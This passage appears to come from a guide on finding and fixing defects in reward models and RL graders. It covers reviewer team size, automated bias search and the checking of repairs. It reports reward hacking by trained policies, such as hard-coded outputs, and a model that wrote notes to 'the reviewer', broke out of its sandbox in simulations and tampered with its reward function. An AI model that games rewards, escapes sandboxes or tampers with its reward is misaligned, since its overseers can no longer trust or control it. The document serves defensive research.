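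## How many reviewers to use and how to combine their findings

Even a careful reviewer on a good schedule misses defects, so many teams add a second reviewer. The second reviewer helps less when both miss the same defects. The benefit also depends on how the team combines their findings, because the team can still drop a defect during discussion after one reviewer has spotted it.

### The formula for independent reviewers

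Suppose each reviewer catches a share *p* of the defects, and one reviewer's success with a given defect has no bearing on another's. One reviewer misses the defect with probability 1 − *p*, and two both miss it with probability (1 − *p*)². The share that at least one of *n* reviewers finds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.3, one reviewer finds 30% of the defects, two find 51%, three find 66% and four find 76%. The second reviewer adds 21 percentage points and the fourth adds only 10, because each additional reviewer can add only defects that the earlier ones missed.

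Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections*, use a version of this formula that gives each reviewer a separate *p*. With this formula, adding reviewers helps most when each one catches few defects. Four people who each catch 10% of the defects find 34% together, compared with 19% for two. Two people who each catch 90% already find 99%, so another two would find almost nothing new.

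### Easy and hard defects

Returns from adding reviewers fall faster than the formula predicts because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the defects are easy, and each reviewer catches them with probability 0.5, while the other half are hard and are caught with probability 0.1. One reviewer still finds 30% of all defects on average. After four reviewers, 6% of the easy defects and 66% of the hard ones remain undetected.

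| Reviewers | All defects equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% |
| 8 | 94% | 78% |

The reviewers in the last column worked separately, but they miss the same defects because those defects are hard for all of them. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, take this idea from earlier work on programs that separate teams write to the same specification. That work showed that even programs written in complete isolation will probably not fail independently, since some inputs are difficult for everyone.

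*A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes an experiment in which nine teams of three graduate students inspected one requirements document with 99 planted defects. The average team found 35% of the defects, and all nine together found 78%. If each team had independently had a 35% chance of finding each defect, together they would have found 98%. They missed about 22 defects instead of the expected two. A model in which each team has a 61% chance of finding each of half the defects and a 9% chance of finding each of the rest comes close to both results, but other mixtures of easy and hard defects would also fit.

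The same correction applies to the 45% starting rate for errors in grader code. The formula gives 70% for two readers and 83% for three. If each reader instead catches 75% of the easier half of the errors and 15% of the harder half, which still averages 45%, two readers find 61% and three find 69%. That split is a guess, but 60% is a safer planning figure than 70% for two similar readers.

### Team size in the Lucent experiment

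The compiler project at Lucent, where two particular reviewers made more difference than the structure of the inspections, also directly tested team size. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) assigned one, two or four reviewers at random to each inspection (*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*).

Team size had no significant effect on detection overall, but single reviewers did worse than pairs. The researchers therefore stopped using single reviewers after seven inspections. Teams of four found no more defects than pairs.

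The result for single reviewers agrees with the formula. The result for teams of four appears to contradict it, since at *p* = 0.3 four people should find about 50% more defects than two. The experiment may have been too small to show the difference. When the researchers planned it, they simulated code with 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines, but the real inspections found a median of 12 true defects per thousand lines, or three or four in a typical unit of 300 lines. Assuming the density varied between units by as much as its average, a comparison of 26 inspections by pairs with 13 by teams of four would miss an increase from 47% to 64% about four times in five.

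A simulation by Boodoo and colleagues shows that team sizes are much easier to compare when every team reads the same document. A study with five teams of each size would detect the difference between two and four reviewers 58% of the time, and one with ten teams of each size would detect it 96% of the time. The Lucent study had more teams but was less sensitive, because each team read different code with an unknown number of defects.

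Chance also misled the researchers early in the study. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1994) wrote a preliminary report under the same title when 17% of the inspections were complete. At that point, inspections looked most effective when two pairs of reviewers read the same code in separate sessions. The full data did not confirm this.

The other explanation is that larger teams lost findings at the meeting. Individual members of the four-person teams found about as many defects as members of pairs, and they rarely found the same ones, so their combined lists should have been longer. But teams of four dropped a larger share of the issues their members had raised, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of these were true defects. The formula describes only the combined lists before a meeting, so it doesn't account for issues dropped there.

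### When another reviewer is worth the cost

Published advice on team size ranges from 2 to 12 people, partly because authors define the best size differently. Boodoo and colleagues defined it as the size that saves the most effort overall. They had 16 professional designers individually inspect the same design diagrams, which contained 19 planted defects, then combined their lists to represent every possible team of 2 to 15. Larger teams always found more defects, but the gains shrank as teams grew.

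The best team size depended on how much effort it took to find and repair a defect later, compared with the effort one person spends to find a defect in review. When it took five times as much, the best team had eight members if they never met and five if they held a two-hour meeting. When it took ten times as much, the best team without a meeting had 15 members, the largest size in the study.

None of the 16 designers had taken part in an inspection before. Adding reviewers helps most when each one finds few defects, so these team sizes are probably too large for experienced staff. Still, a defect in a reward model can mean training the policy again, which could easily take more than ten times the effort of finding the defect in review. The extra effort is therefore a poor reason, by itself, to stop at two reviewers.

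### What meetings add and what they lose

Supporters of inspection meetings expect people to find defects together that none of them would find alone. A meeting gain is a defect that nobody had noted before the meeting. Humphrey put meeting gains at about 25% of all defects found, on average. Votta measured about 5% in design inspections at AT&T (50 inspections according to one account, 13 according to another), and the figure in the Lucent experiment was 30%.

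Porter and colleagues suggest that Votta's reviewers may have prepared more thoroughly, because design errors do more damage, and that their larger teams had already found more defects before they met. Meetings can also lose defects, when one that a member found alone never reaches the final list. In the 1995 student experiment on scenarios, these losses cancelled the gains from meeting.

Some of the gain may also come from spending more time on the material. In another experiment that Porter and colleagues describe in their review, 21 graduate students either met after their first reading or used the time to read the document again alone. The second reading uncovered more new defects than the meetings did, and the teams that reread found more in total. The experiment was small, and the researchers call for replications.

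A nominal team is a set of people who never meet and whose lists of defects someone else merges. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* reports on 31 teams that inspected a requirements document. In every class of severity, the merged lists from individual preparation contained significantly more defects than the lists the same teams agreed on after meeting.

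*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared reviews with and without meetings, using 24 groups of three people. Meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, but they produced significantly fewer false alarms. Participants also preferred them.

When people review together, only one person can speak at a time, some may leave the work to others, and a junior reviewer may keep quiet about a doubt that sounds foolish. Votta proposed that the author meet each reviewer separately instead. According to Votta's model, separate meetings take less effort than a joint meeting for up to 20 reviewers, but they lose the additional 5% of defects found in joint meetings.

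### One flag, a majority or a discussion

When several reviewers judge the same material, the team needs a rule for deciding which flags to pursue. If it pursues every flag, it misses fewer defects but has to investigate every reviewer's false alarms. Requiring a majority vote removes most false alarms but also discards any defect that only one reviewer noticed.

The table uses the earlier batch of 600 scored pairs, 12 of which reveal a defect. It assumes that three independent reviewers each flag 30% of those 12 pairs and 5% of the rest. The last row also assumes that discussion removes 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the true findings, but these two percentages do not come from any experiment.

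| Rule | Defects found, of 12 | False alarms, of 588 sound pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 3.6 | 29 |
| Any one of three flags | 7.9 | 84 |
| At least two of three flags | 2.6 | 4 |
| Any one flag, then discussion | 7.1 | 17 |

When each reviewer catches less than half of the defects, three reviewers using majority rule find fewer defects than one reviewer working alone. The effect is worst for defects that are hard to spot. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting a defect, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three flags it, but less than a 3% chance that at least two do.

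Majority voting works well when most people are right most of the time. In a search for defects that most people miss, one flag should be enough to start a check. SWE-bench Verified treated its annotators' ratings similarly, and one severe rating out of three could exclude a task. In the example, the any-flag rule produces about 92 flags. Checking them at five minutes each takes under eight hours, compared with a total of 60 hours for three people to each read 600 pairs at two minutes a pair.

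Discussion is most useful after this point. Johnson and Tjahjono's result suggests that discussion removes false alarms well, but the Lucent result suggests that it can also remove true findings. A team can limit the loss of true findings by merging the written lists before anyone meets, so that each flag stays until someone gives a reason to drop it.

### When reviewers share the labellers' preferences

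Reviewers of a reward model may also miss the same defects because they share the preferences of the labellers whose choices trained it. A company may well recruit its reviewers from those labellers or train them with the same instructions. If the labellers favoured confident answers, the reward model will score such answers highly, and reviewers with the same preference will not notice a problem when a confident wrong answer scores well.

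Adding reviewers who share a blind spot does not remove it. Suppose nobody in a group would recognise 40% of the defects, and each person catches half of the rest. One reviewer finds 30%, four find 56% and eight find just under 60%, which is the most that any number of them could find. If one of the four is replaced by an outsider who catches 30% of the defects the others can recognise and 30% of those they cannot, the four find 67%, more than the eight similar reviewers.

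Reviewers who share blind spots will find them hard to notice, because their lists of defects overlap heavily, which makes the review look thorough. Any estimate of the remaining defects based on that overlap will be too low.

This argument is based on how reward models learn, and there seem to be no measurements of how often reviewers' misses coincide with labellers' mistakes. The overlap should matter most for surface biases such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, where the defect is itself a matter of taste. It should matter least for grader code, since a programmer who prefers confident prose can still notice that a script reads the wrong line. Unlisted correlations are hard to see for a different reason, since most of the material doesn't reveal them to anyone.

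### Different reviewers before more reviewers

Reviewers with opposite strengths can find more defects together than the independence formula predicts. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of catching each defect in one half of the set and a 10% chance of catching each defect in the other half, and a second person has the reverse pattern. Each finds 30% of the defects alone, on average. Together they find 55%, compared with 51% for independent reviewers and 47% for two people with the same strengths. Four people, two of each kind, find 80%, slightly more than eight people of one kind. Real reviewers will seldom complement each other this well.

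The best experimental support for giving reviewers different roles is the gain that the Bosch pairs made by reading this way, although the new reading method may account for part of it. The Lucent researchers also expected more improvement from better ways of detecting defects than from reorganising teams. The support for mixing professional backgrounds is weaker, resting on the observation that reviewers differ a great deal and on the argument about shared preferences. Mixing backgrounds is reasonable to try, but a team should test it with planted defects.

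Giving each reviewer different material also has a drawback, because fewer people check each part. If only one person reads the grader code, the expected detection rate for its bugs falls from about 60% to 45%. Porter and colleagues suggest that many practitioners avoid specialised roles for this reason.

A four-person team building a medical reward model could have two programmers read the grader code separately. A pharmacist who had labelled none of the data could judge the scored pairs, and the fourth person could compare policy outputs from early and late in training. The pharmacist and the fourth person could then swap samples of their material, which would give the team a second chance to catch some of the defects there too.

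## Adding automated search to human review

Even a well-mixed team reads only a few hundred pairs and policy outputs. Training draws tens of thousands of responses from the policy, and it starts to reinforce a rare defect after the defect turns up only a few times. Software can search at closer to that scale, though people still have to judge what it finds.

### Reading 300 responses

Suppose that 0.1% of a policy's responses show a defect. The chance that a sample of *n* responses contains at least one of them is

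$$1 - 0.999^n$$

A reviewer who reads 300 responses has a 26% chance of seeing a defect that appears in one of every 1,000. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. The reviewer also has to recognise the defect. If reviewers recognise it one time in three, roughly the rate estimated earlier for rare defects, the chance of catching it in 300 responses falls to about 10%.

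Training draws far more responses than this. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems with a known loophole in the grader. The runs produced over 19.3 million responses, or about 59,000 each. In a run of that size, a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of responses would appear about 59 times even if training did not encourage it. A behaviour that occurs in 0.01% would appear about six times, while a reviewer who reads 300 responses would have a 3% chance of seeing it.

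Training also amplifies rare exploits. Deng and colleagues used a common algorithm called GRPO, which draws a group of responses to each prompt and measures how many standard deviations each reward is above or below the group's average. If 15 of 16 responses score 0 and one scores 1 by exploiting the loophole, that one's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the update pushes the policy strongly towards it. If the other 63 responses in a group of 64 scored 0, it would be 7.9 standard deviations above. A larger group is also more likely to contain an exploit, and in the experiments larger groups could make exploits reach half of the responses earlier in training.

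A behaviour's initial frequency is a poor guide to how soon it takes over. In one setting, many programs passed the visible example tests with code that was simply wrong, and far fewer hard-coded the expected outputs, yet hard-coding came to dominate. Some policies that began with more exploits also took longer to reach the halfway mark.

Discovery is not certain either. In the rubric experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the policy never exploited two of the eight planted bonuses. The timing of the other six seemed to depend on whether the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers. For the two bonuses exploited last, after step 450, the odds of the feature appearing in a successful answer were about half the odds in an unsuccessful one. For the three exploited before step 120, the odds were about equal. Defects that reward features already found in good answers are therefore likely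 to cause trouble soonest, and they are probably the hardest for a reader to notice.

### Low average error and bad behaviour

A reward model that is very accurate on average can still have defects worth finding. Lukas (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarises a mathematical analysis of why. Developers measure a reward model's error on responses like those in its training data, but the policy can produce other kinds. The result can be an error-regret mismatch, in which the reward model has a low average error but the policy that maximises it has high regret, meaning that the policy's true reward is far below the best achievable.

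Suppose a reward model correctly scores all ordinary answers 0, but gives 5 to one rare, harmful style of answer that deserves −5. If that style makes up 0.1% of the data, the average error is 0.01 points, which looks excellent. But a policy that always answers in that style earns a reward of 5 when it deserves −5.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model helps less than one might expect. Under the objective given earlier, the best possible policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the harmful style also makes up 0.1% of the starting model's answers, it makes up more than half of the final policy's answers once β falls below about 0.72. If the style were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would fall only to about 0.36. Making a defect rarer therefore reduces a human reader's chance of finding it much more than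 it hinders an optimiser from exploiting it.

Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous questions with every space replaced by a cat emoji. The training data will contain almost no such answers, so scoring them wrongly adds almost nothing to the reward model's training loss. A small enough average error would restore the guarantee, but the error allowed shrinks with the probability of the rarest behaviour, so for language it is too small to achieve. This worst-case analysis shows that an accurate reward model can have a disastrous flaw, but Lukas points out that deep learning usually does better than the worst case.

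A second theoretical result is more reassuring. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that errors on initially improbable responses have a negligible effect on training by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. Their result is compatible with that of Lukas, because it covers a limited amount of training, while Lukas considers the policy that optimisation would eventually reach. In their proof, the starting probability below which errors can be ignored shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. They also studied a simplified policy with a single prompt and left out GRPO's rescaling, which magnifies rare successes.

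Shang and colleagues found that some reward model errors help training. For example, scoring a mediocre answer too low can stop the policy from settling on it. They developed versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much each mistake harms training. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak. Reviewers should therefore focus more on the errors the policy is likely to encounter during training than on the number of pairs the reward model gets wrong.

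### Searching for biases step by step

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy looked for such answers without training a policy. They ran a five-step search on Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model with the preference for triple spaces, across 20 topics such as medical advice and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory.

1. Propose. Six open language models answer a set of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and suggests attributes that go with high scores. The researchers did not tell it that they were looking for biases, so that it would not simply list the famous ones. Merging similar suggestions leaves up to 64 candidates.
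2. Build counterfactual pairs. A language model makes these by rewriting existing answers to add the attribute.
3. Compare. The reward model and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assess both versions. A candidate counts as a bias if it raises the reward against the judge's preference.
4. Mutate. The search keeps the candidates that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge, and a language model writes four variations of each. These go back to step 2, and the cycle runs for five rounds.
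5. Validate. The remaining candidates face new prompts and rewriting models from three different companies, with a statistical correction for the number of candidates. The researchers then remove duplicates and any attribute that people would not find undesirable.

This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on prompts not used in the search, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven may still be real biases, because the final test used a stricter threshold that a weak bias can fail.

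The mutation step can propose attributes that the sampled answers lack. The search that found triple spacing started from a typo in one sampled answer, which led to a candidate about spelling errors. Adding spelling errors lowered the reward model's score by 0.40. Two rounds later the candidate had changed to extra spaces between words, which raised the score by 0.91. After another round it had changed to triple spaces, which appeared in essentially none of the original answers. When the researchers gave three versions of the search the same budget of 320 candidates, the version with the most rounds did best and the version with a single large batch did worst, but they ran each version only once.

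### What the recall test measured

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested what the search might miss by injecting three known biases into a reward model: a preference for answers that open with a word like "Sure", for section headings, and for lists. They checked only whether the first step proposed the right attribute, so the test doesn't measure how many true biases the later filters discard.

The step often succeeded even when random noise almost hid the injected bias. This suggests that the language model names conspicuous features whether or not the rewards give evidence of a bias involving them, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Success depended much more on how often the attribute appeared in the sampled answers than on the amount of noise. The success rate was highest when many of the answers had the attribute and many did not.

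Each measured rate came from only 10 trials. A result of 10 successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and 5 out of 10 with anything from 24% to 76%. The researchers conclude that the search probably missed no obvious and pervasive bias, which is reasonable for features like headings. But if a bonus applies to only one answer in a thousand, the sample used in the first step may not contain an example, just as a human reader's sample may not.

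### Testing a fixed list

A team that already suspects particular defects can test for them directly. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models with ten fixed changes, including typing errors and a random username in the prompt, and synonyms and translation in the responses. For each pair of responses, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the probability that the model gives to the better one, and recorded how far it dropped after the change.

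Zang and colleagues then tested whether the average drop could be due to chance. If a change had no systematic effect, each drop could just as easily have been a rise of the same size. The test flips the sign of each drop at random, many times, and counts how often the average is at least as extreme as the real one. If this happens in 4 of 999 random versions, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Each of the ten tests could produce a false alarm, so they also adjusted the thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among the findings. They also report an effect size, because with enough pairs even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant.

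On chat prompts, only four of the 26 models had no significant drop on any of the ten changes. Skywork-V2-8B had significant drops on six, the largest for translation and synonyms. The change that added extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt had no significant effect on it. A reviewer who relied on this list would have had no reason to suspect a preference for triple spaces in the response, so the list and the open search complement each other.

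A drop in confidence is worth investigating but doesn't prove there is a defect. If the probability for the better response falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly. Zang and colleagues found that the drops predicted problems in training. Across ten reward models, the rank correlation was −0.88 between a model's risk score and how well a policy trained under similar changes performed against one trained without them. However, they deliberately picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out medium-risk models tends to strengthen a correlation.

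### When a search stops finding new biases

The obvious sign that a team can stop searching is that new rounds find nothing. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for biases in language models that judge pairs of answers. A teacher model rewrites wrong answers to show a known bias, and the judge explains the mistakes it then makes. The teacher checks these explanations for signs of further biases. The search adds a new bias to the list if rewriting answers to show it raises the judge's error rate on a separate benchmark. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, four rounds found 9, 4, 1 and 0 new biases.

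The number of new biases found per round can fall toward zero while many remain, because the search may be able to reach only some of them. Suppose a search can reach only 15 biases and each round finds 60% of those not yet found. It would find 9, then 3.6, 1.4 and 0.6 on average, whether the judge had 15 biases in total or 150.

Other results in the paper suggest that the method limited how many biases the search found. With one teacher model, the search found 29 biases in a Llama judge, but with two other teachers it found 19 and 9. In a single round on a Mistral judge, it found 12 biases using a quarter of the data and 27 using all of it.

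The counts are also rough, because the rule for accepting a bias includes no significance test. "Moral licensing" was counted because it raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, but the error rate on the unaltered benchmark was also 37.1% in two later rounds. The list for the same judge also includes both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", which could well be the same defect.

When the curve flattens, it makes sense to change the method. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, used the reward model's own scores to guide the search. A language model trained on the preferences proposes likely next words, and at each step the search picks one that keeps the reward low. This should produce a good answer with a bad score. To find bad answers with good scores, they reversed the procedure and used a model trained on flipped preferences. Random edits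 and prompts based on a list of attributes found bad answers that the reward model overrated, but largely failed to find good answers that it underrated. The guided search found both. It produces only individual failures, so someone still has to work out what they have in common.

None of these studies measured what share of a reward model's defects an automated search finds. Running a search is a good reason to expect fewer defects to reach deployment, but it doesn't justify adding a fixed number of percentage points to the expected detection rate.

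### What people still have to decide

This kind of search lists disagreements between a reward model and a judge, some of which are not defects. One of the 17 candidates from Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy was a suggestion, in replies about conspiracy theories, to see a mental health professional if the topic causes distress. Another was a short checklist for reporting unethical behaviour to the police. A developer might reasonably want either in some conversations and find it insulting or useless in others. The judge can't determine whether they are defects, because that depends on what the developer wants the system to do.

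People also need to check the pairs. Lai and colleagues used their search to build a harder benchmark for judges, and four trained researchers checked 1,341 cases in which a strong model had picked the supposedly wrong answer. In 163 of these (12%), the two answers came to the same result, so there was no wrong answer to pick.

The table shows a reasonable division of labour based on these studies.

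| Task | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Writes many prompts for each topic | Choose the topics, especially those where a bad answer does most harm |
| Proposing attributes | Suggests and varies hundreds | Add suspicions from their knowledge of the subject |
| Building pairs | Rewrites the answers | Read a sample for unintended changes |
| Testing | Scores the pairs and computes the statistics | Decide beforehand how large an effect matters |
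| Deciding what is a defect | Ranks the disagreements | Merge duplicates and judge what is undesirable |

At two minutes a pair, reading 20 pairs for each of 17 candidates would take about 11 hours, while reading 3,000 responses in the hope of finding one rare defect would take 100 hours. The team should plan for more than one search, since a policy may find new exploits after the reward model is retrained.

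Reviewers can also use software to decide what to read first. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from completed training runs how an exploit on one prompt makes exploits on others more likely. It ranks prompts by this influence, and the answers to its top three included a program that hard-coded a few outputs and returned 0 for everything else. A reviewer with time for only 300 responses could start with the highest-ranked prompts instead of a random sample.

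### Errors that the judge shares

The search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy discards any attribute that the judge also favors, so a defect that the judge shares with the reward model never reaches a human reviewer, however many rounds the search runs.

Some evidence suggests that models do share such errors. Lai and colleagues based their harder benchmark on ten biases they had found in a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o's error rate was 74.7% on this benchmark, compared with 36.7% on the original. Part of this rise comes from selection, because the researchers kept only cases that another model, Qwen3-32B, had misjudged twice. Still, models from several companies did worse on these cases, even though they were chosen for one model's mistakes.

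Wang, Hao and colleagues reported on a policy that benefited from an error of this kind. The policy, trained with a bonus for self-praise, scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But it scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, on a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The researchers suspect that the evaluator favored the same patterns that the policy had learned to exploit.

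Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their starting models, so a judge from the same family as the reward model is a poor choice. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy avoided this by using Claude to judge a reward model based on Llama. They expected the choice of judge to matter little as long as it was capable and well aligned, but they did not try a second one. A team could use judges from several families, and replace the judge with an answer key wherever a question has a definite answer. It could also have people read pairs for the attributes that raised the reward most and that the judge also favored, because the search would otherwise discard those attributes without human review.

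## Judging flags and checking repairs

Human review and automated search both produce a list of flags, but flagging a defect doesn't remove it from the grader. A team still has to decide which flags are real, change the grader, and check that the change worked. It can fail at any of these steps, so it usually removes a smaller share of defects than it detects.

### Rework and follow-up in code inspection

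In both Fagan's procedure and NASA's software handbook, the author repairs the errors and the moderator checks the repairs. Fagan allowed about 16 hours of rework for every thousand lines of inspected systems code. At the code inspection, the moderator pointed out the parts that had changed since the design inspection, so the team could read them with special care. Fagan also recommended a simple inspection of each fix once it compiled, to reduce the number of bad fixes.

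Fagan warned that people tend to put off rework when they are busy, and this happened in the compiler project at Lucent. Some code authors there left their repairs for slow periods. Porter and colleagues reported a median of 21 working days from the request for an inspection to the last repair.

The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes Jones's figure that roughly 7% of software repairs add a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, studied fixes for post-release bugs in four large operating systems. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. Developers who had never worked on the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes, which is a reason to have someone who knows the grader repair it.

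Operating systems are harder to repair than most grader scripts, so the second estimate may be too high for grader code. Neither estimate covers retraining a learned reward model.

### How often reviewers reject sound work

Most flags in a code inspection don't lead to a defect. In the Lucent project, 13% of the issues that individual reviewers wrote down were true defects. The teams dropped about 26% of the issues at their meetings. Of the issues they recorded there, 18% were true defects, 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and 22% led to no change. Porter and colleagues classified the issues after the programmers who wrote the code had attempted the repairs, because they thought the programmers understood the issues better by then.

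In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often experts reject work that other people have already accepted. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed patches for three projects. The patches included 47 that humans had written and the projects had merged years before, but the maintainers did not know which these were. They rejected 32% of the 47. With so few patches, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 46%.

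Many of these rejections were probably matters of taste. The maintainers rated about 85% of the merged patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so perhaps 15% had what they saw as a serious problem. They also worked without the usual automated checks, and METR notes that a project's standards can change. Judgements of chatbot answers involve at least as much taste, so a team's reviewers will probably flag a fair number of sound pairs.

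METR's 32% is the share of sound work that was wrongly flagged, while the 22% at Lucent is the share of flags that were false alarms. When defects are rare, a large share of flags can be false alarms even if reviewers wrongly flag little of the sound work. In the earlier example of 600 scored pairs, one reviewer wrongly flagged only 5% of the sound pairs, yet about nine in ten of that reviewer's flags were false alarms.

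Asking reviewers to explain their verdicts may lead them to raise more false flags. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six language models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain it and propose a fix. It isn't known whether people react the same way. A flag with a fluent explanation still needs evidence, such as an input on which the grader gives the wrong score.

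A team should also keep separate counts for different kinds of flag. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers. It found that 3% of the leading systems' flags on general issues were false, compared with 30% of their flags on mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% of those in machine-learning papers. A single overall rate would have made the general flags look less reliable than they were.

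Some apparent false alarms are real defects of another kind. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) induced a particular false claim in some answers and asked a model judge to flag factual errors. People then checked 25 cases in which the judge had flagged an answer that seemed to avoid the claim. In 22 of them the answer contained a different error, so a reviewer looking only for the induced claim could have dismissed those flags. None of the 25 was clearly a false alarm.

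### Anthropic's flagged environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a case in which flags arrived faster than people could judge them. Anthropic trains its Claude models in large numbers of reinforcement-learning environments, each a task with its own grader. By spring 2026, software was reviewing every environment before and during training, and a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. But staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them.

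A backlog like this grows as long as software flags environments faster than people can settle them. Suppose software flags 50 environments a week and people can settle 40. After ten weeks, 100 are waiting. If no new environments arrive after that, the same people can clear the backlog in two and a half weeks.

Anthropic had already seen the effects of faulty environments in training. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, and it was adding too many caveats to its answers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic also found that several misconfigurations in the code that runs the environments had caused some training runs to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its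 reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It overhauled the code and now requires rewards and environments to conform to an agreed specification. Environment owners used the pause to test and fix their environments. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it was used in another training run.

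The freeze served both aims that Fagan (2002) gives for inspection in *A History of Software Inspections*: to fix the defects in the product and to fix whatever in the development process caused them. Fagan complains that organisations most often skip the second. A team that repairs 20 environments but leaves their faulty template unchanged will soon have more to repair.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of its production environments. Some allowed reward hacking, while others had broken tasks or faulty settings, and none went back into use until someone had repaired it. Calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many defective environments the review missed. Suppose the mix had 1,000 environments and the review correctly flagged 100. If 125 were defective, the review caught 80% of them, but if 400 were defective, it caught only 25%. One environment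 can also have several defects, so the number of defective environments doesn't show how many defects there were.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. The detection system missed other flawed environments altogether. The company does not give a number for either group, so it is unknown how many defects were missed because of reviewers' mistakes. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects closer work with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise. More precise flags may matter as much as stricter criteria, since reviewers who see mostly false alarms have good reason to expect the next flag to be false too.

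To see how much harm such environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward function. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Because the training concentrated on hackable environments, the result is weak evidence of the effect of one wrongly dismissed flag among thousands of sound environments.

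### Repairs that reject correct work

A repair can also look right but be wrong. Rajan audited programming tasks, found that many test suites accept incorrect patches, and tried to repair 11 of the tasks. A language model wrote new tests to block the known exploits, and a model judge read each test to assess whether it would work. The judge rated 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired.

Rajan then ran a sample of eight tests that the judge had approved. Only one did what it should. Six failed on the correct solution, and the eighth could not run in its test file. One of the six required a function to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, when the function does the opposite. The judge had reasoned correctly about what each test would check, but had not noticed when a test didn't run properly or required the wrong behaviour.

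With any of those six tests in place, a policy that solved the task properly would have received no reward, so the repair would have replaced one defect with another.

Rajan's remedy was to run every new test on the correct solution before the judge saw it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed on the correct solution. When the model could try again after a failure, 9 of the 11 tasks ended with an approved repair, compared with 3 without retries. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a more elaborate prompt. The 9 approvals still depend partly on the judge's opinion, because the procedure did not run the new tests on the exploits they were meant to block. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may well write fewer faulty tests, but running a test on a known correct solution takes so little effort that it is worth doing whoever wrote the test.

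### New exploits after retraining

A defect in a learned reward model can't be fixed by editing a line of code, so the usual repair is to retrain the model on examples that penalise the defect. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. When the policy trained on that reward alone, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

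In a second run, another language model read samples of the policy's replies, looked for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote a penalty for each. It found 20, including asking several questions in one reply. The researchers used this list to build about 15,000 new training pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply had a high score and none of the 20 behaviours, while the other reply had at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 original examples.

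The policy also hacked the new reward model. Its reward kept rising, while its score on a separate counselling benchmark rose at first and then fell. Most of the new undesirable behaviours were different from the first 20.

The retraining probably reduced the listed behaviours, but the experiment doesn't establish this conclusively, because two training runs might produce different lists even against the same reward model. The experiment also covered only one domain. The origin of the new exploits is unclear. A policy is unlikely to use a weaker exploit while a stronger one yields more reward, so some of the new exploits may come from defects that were already in the original reward model, and retraining may have introduced others.

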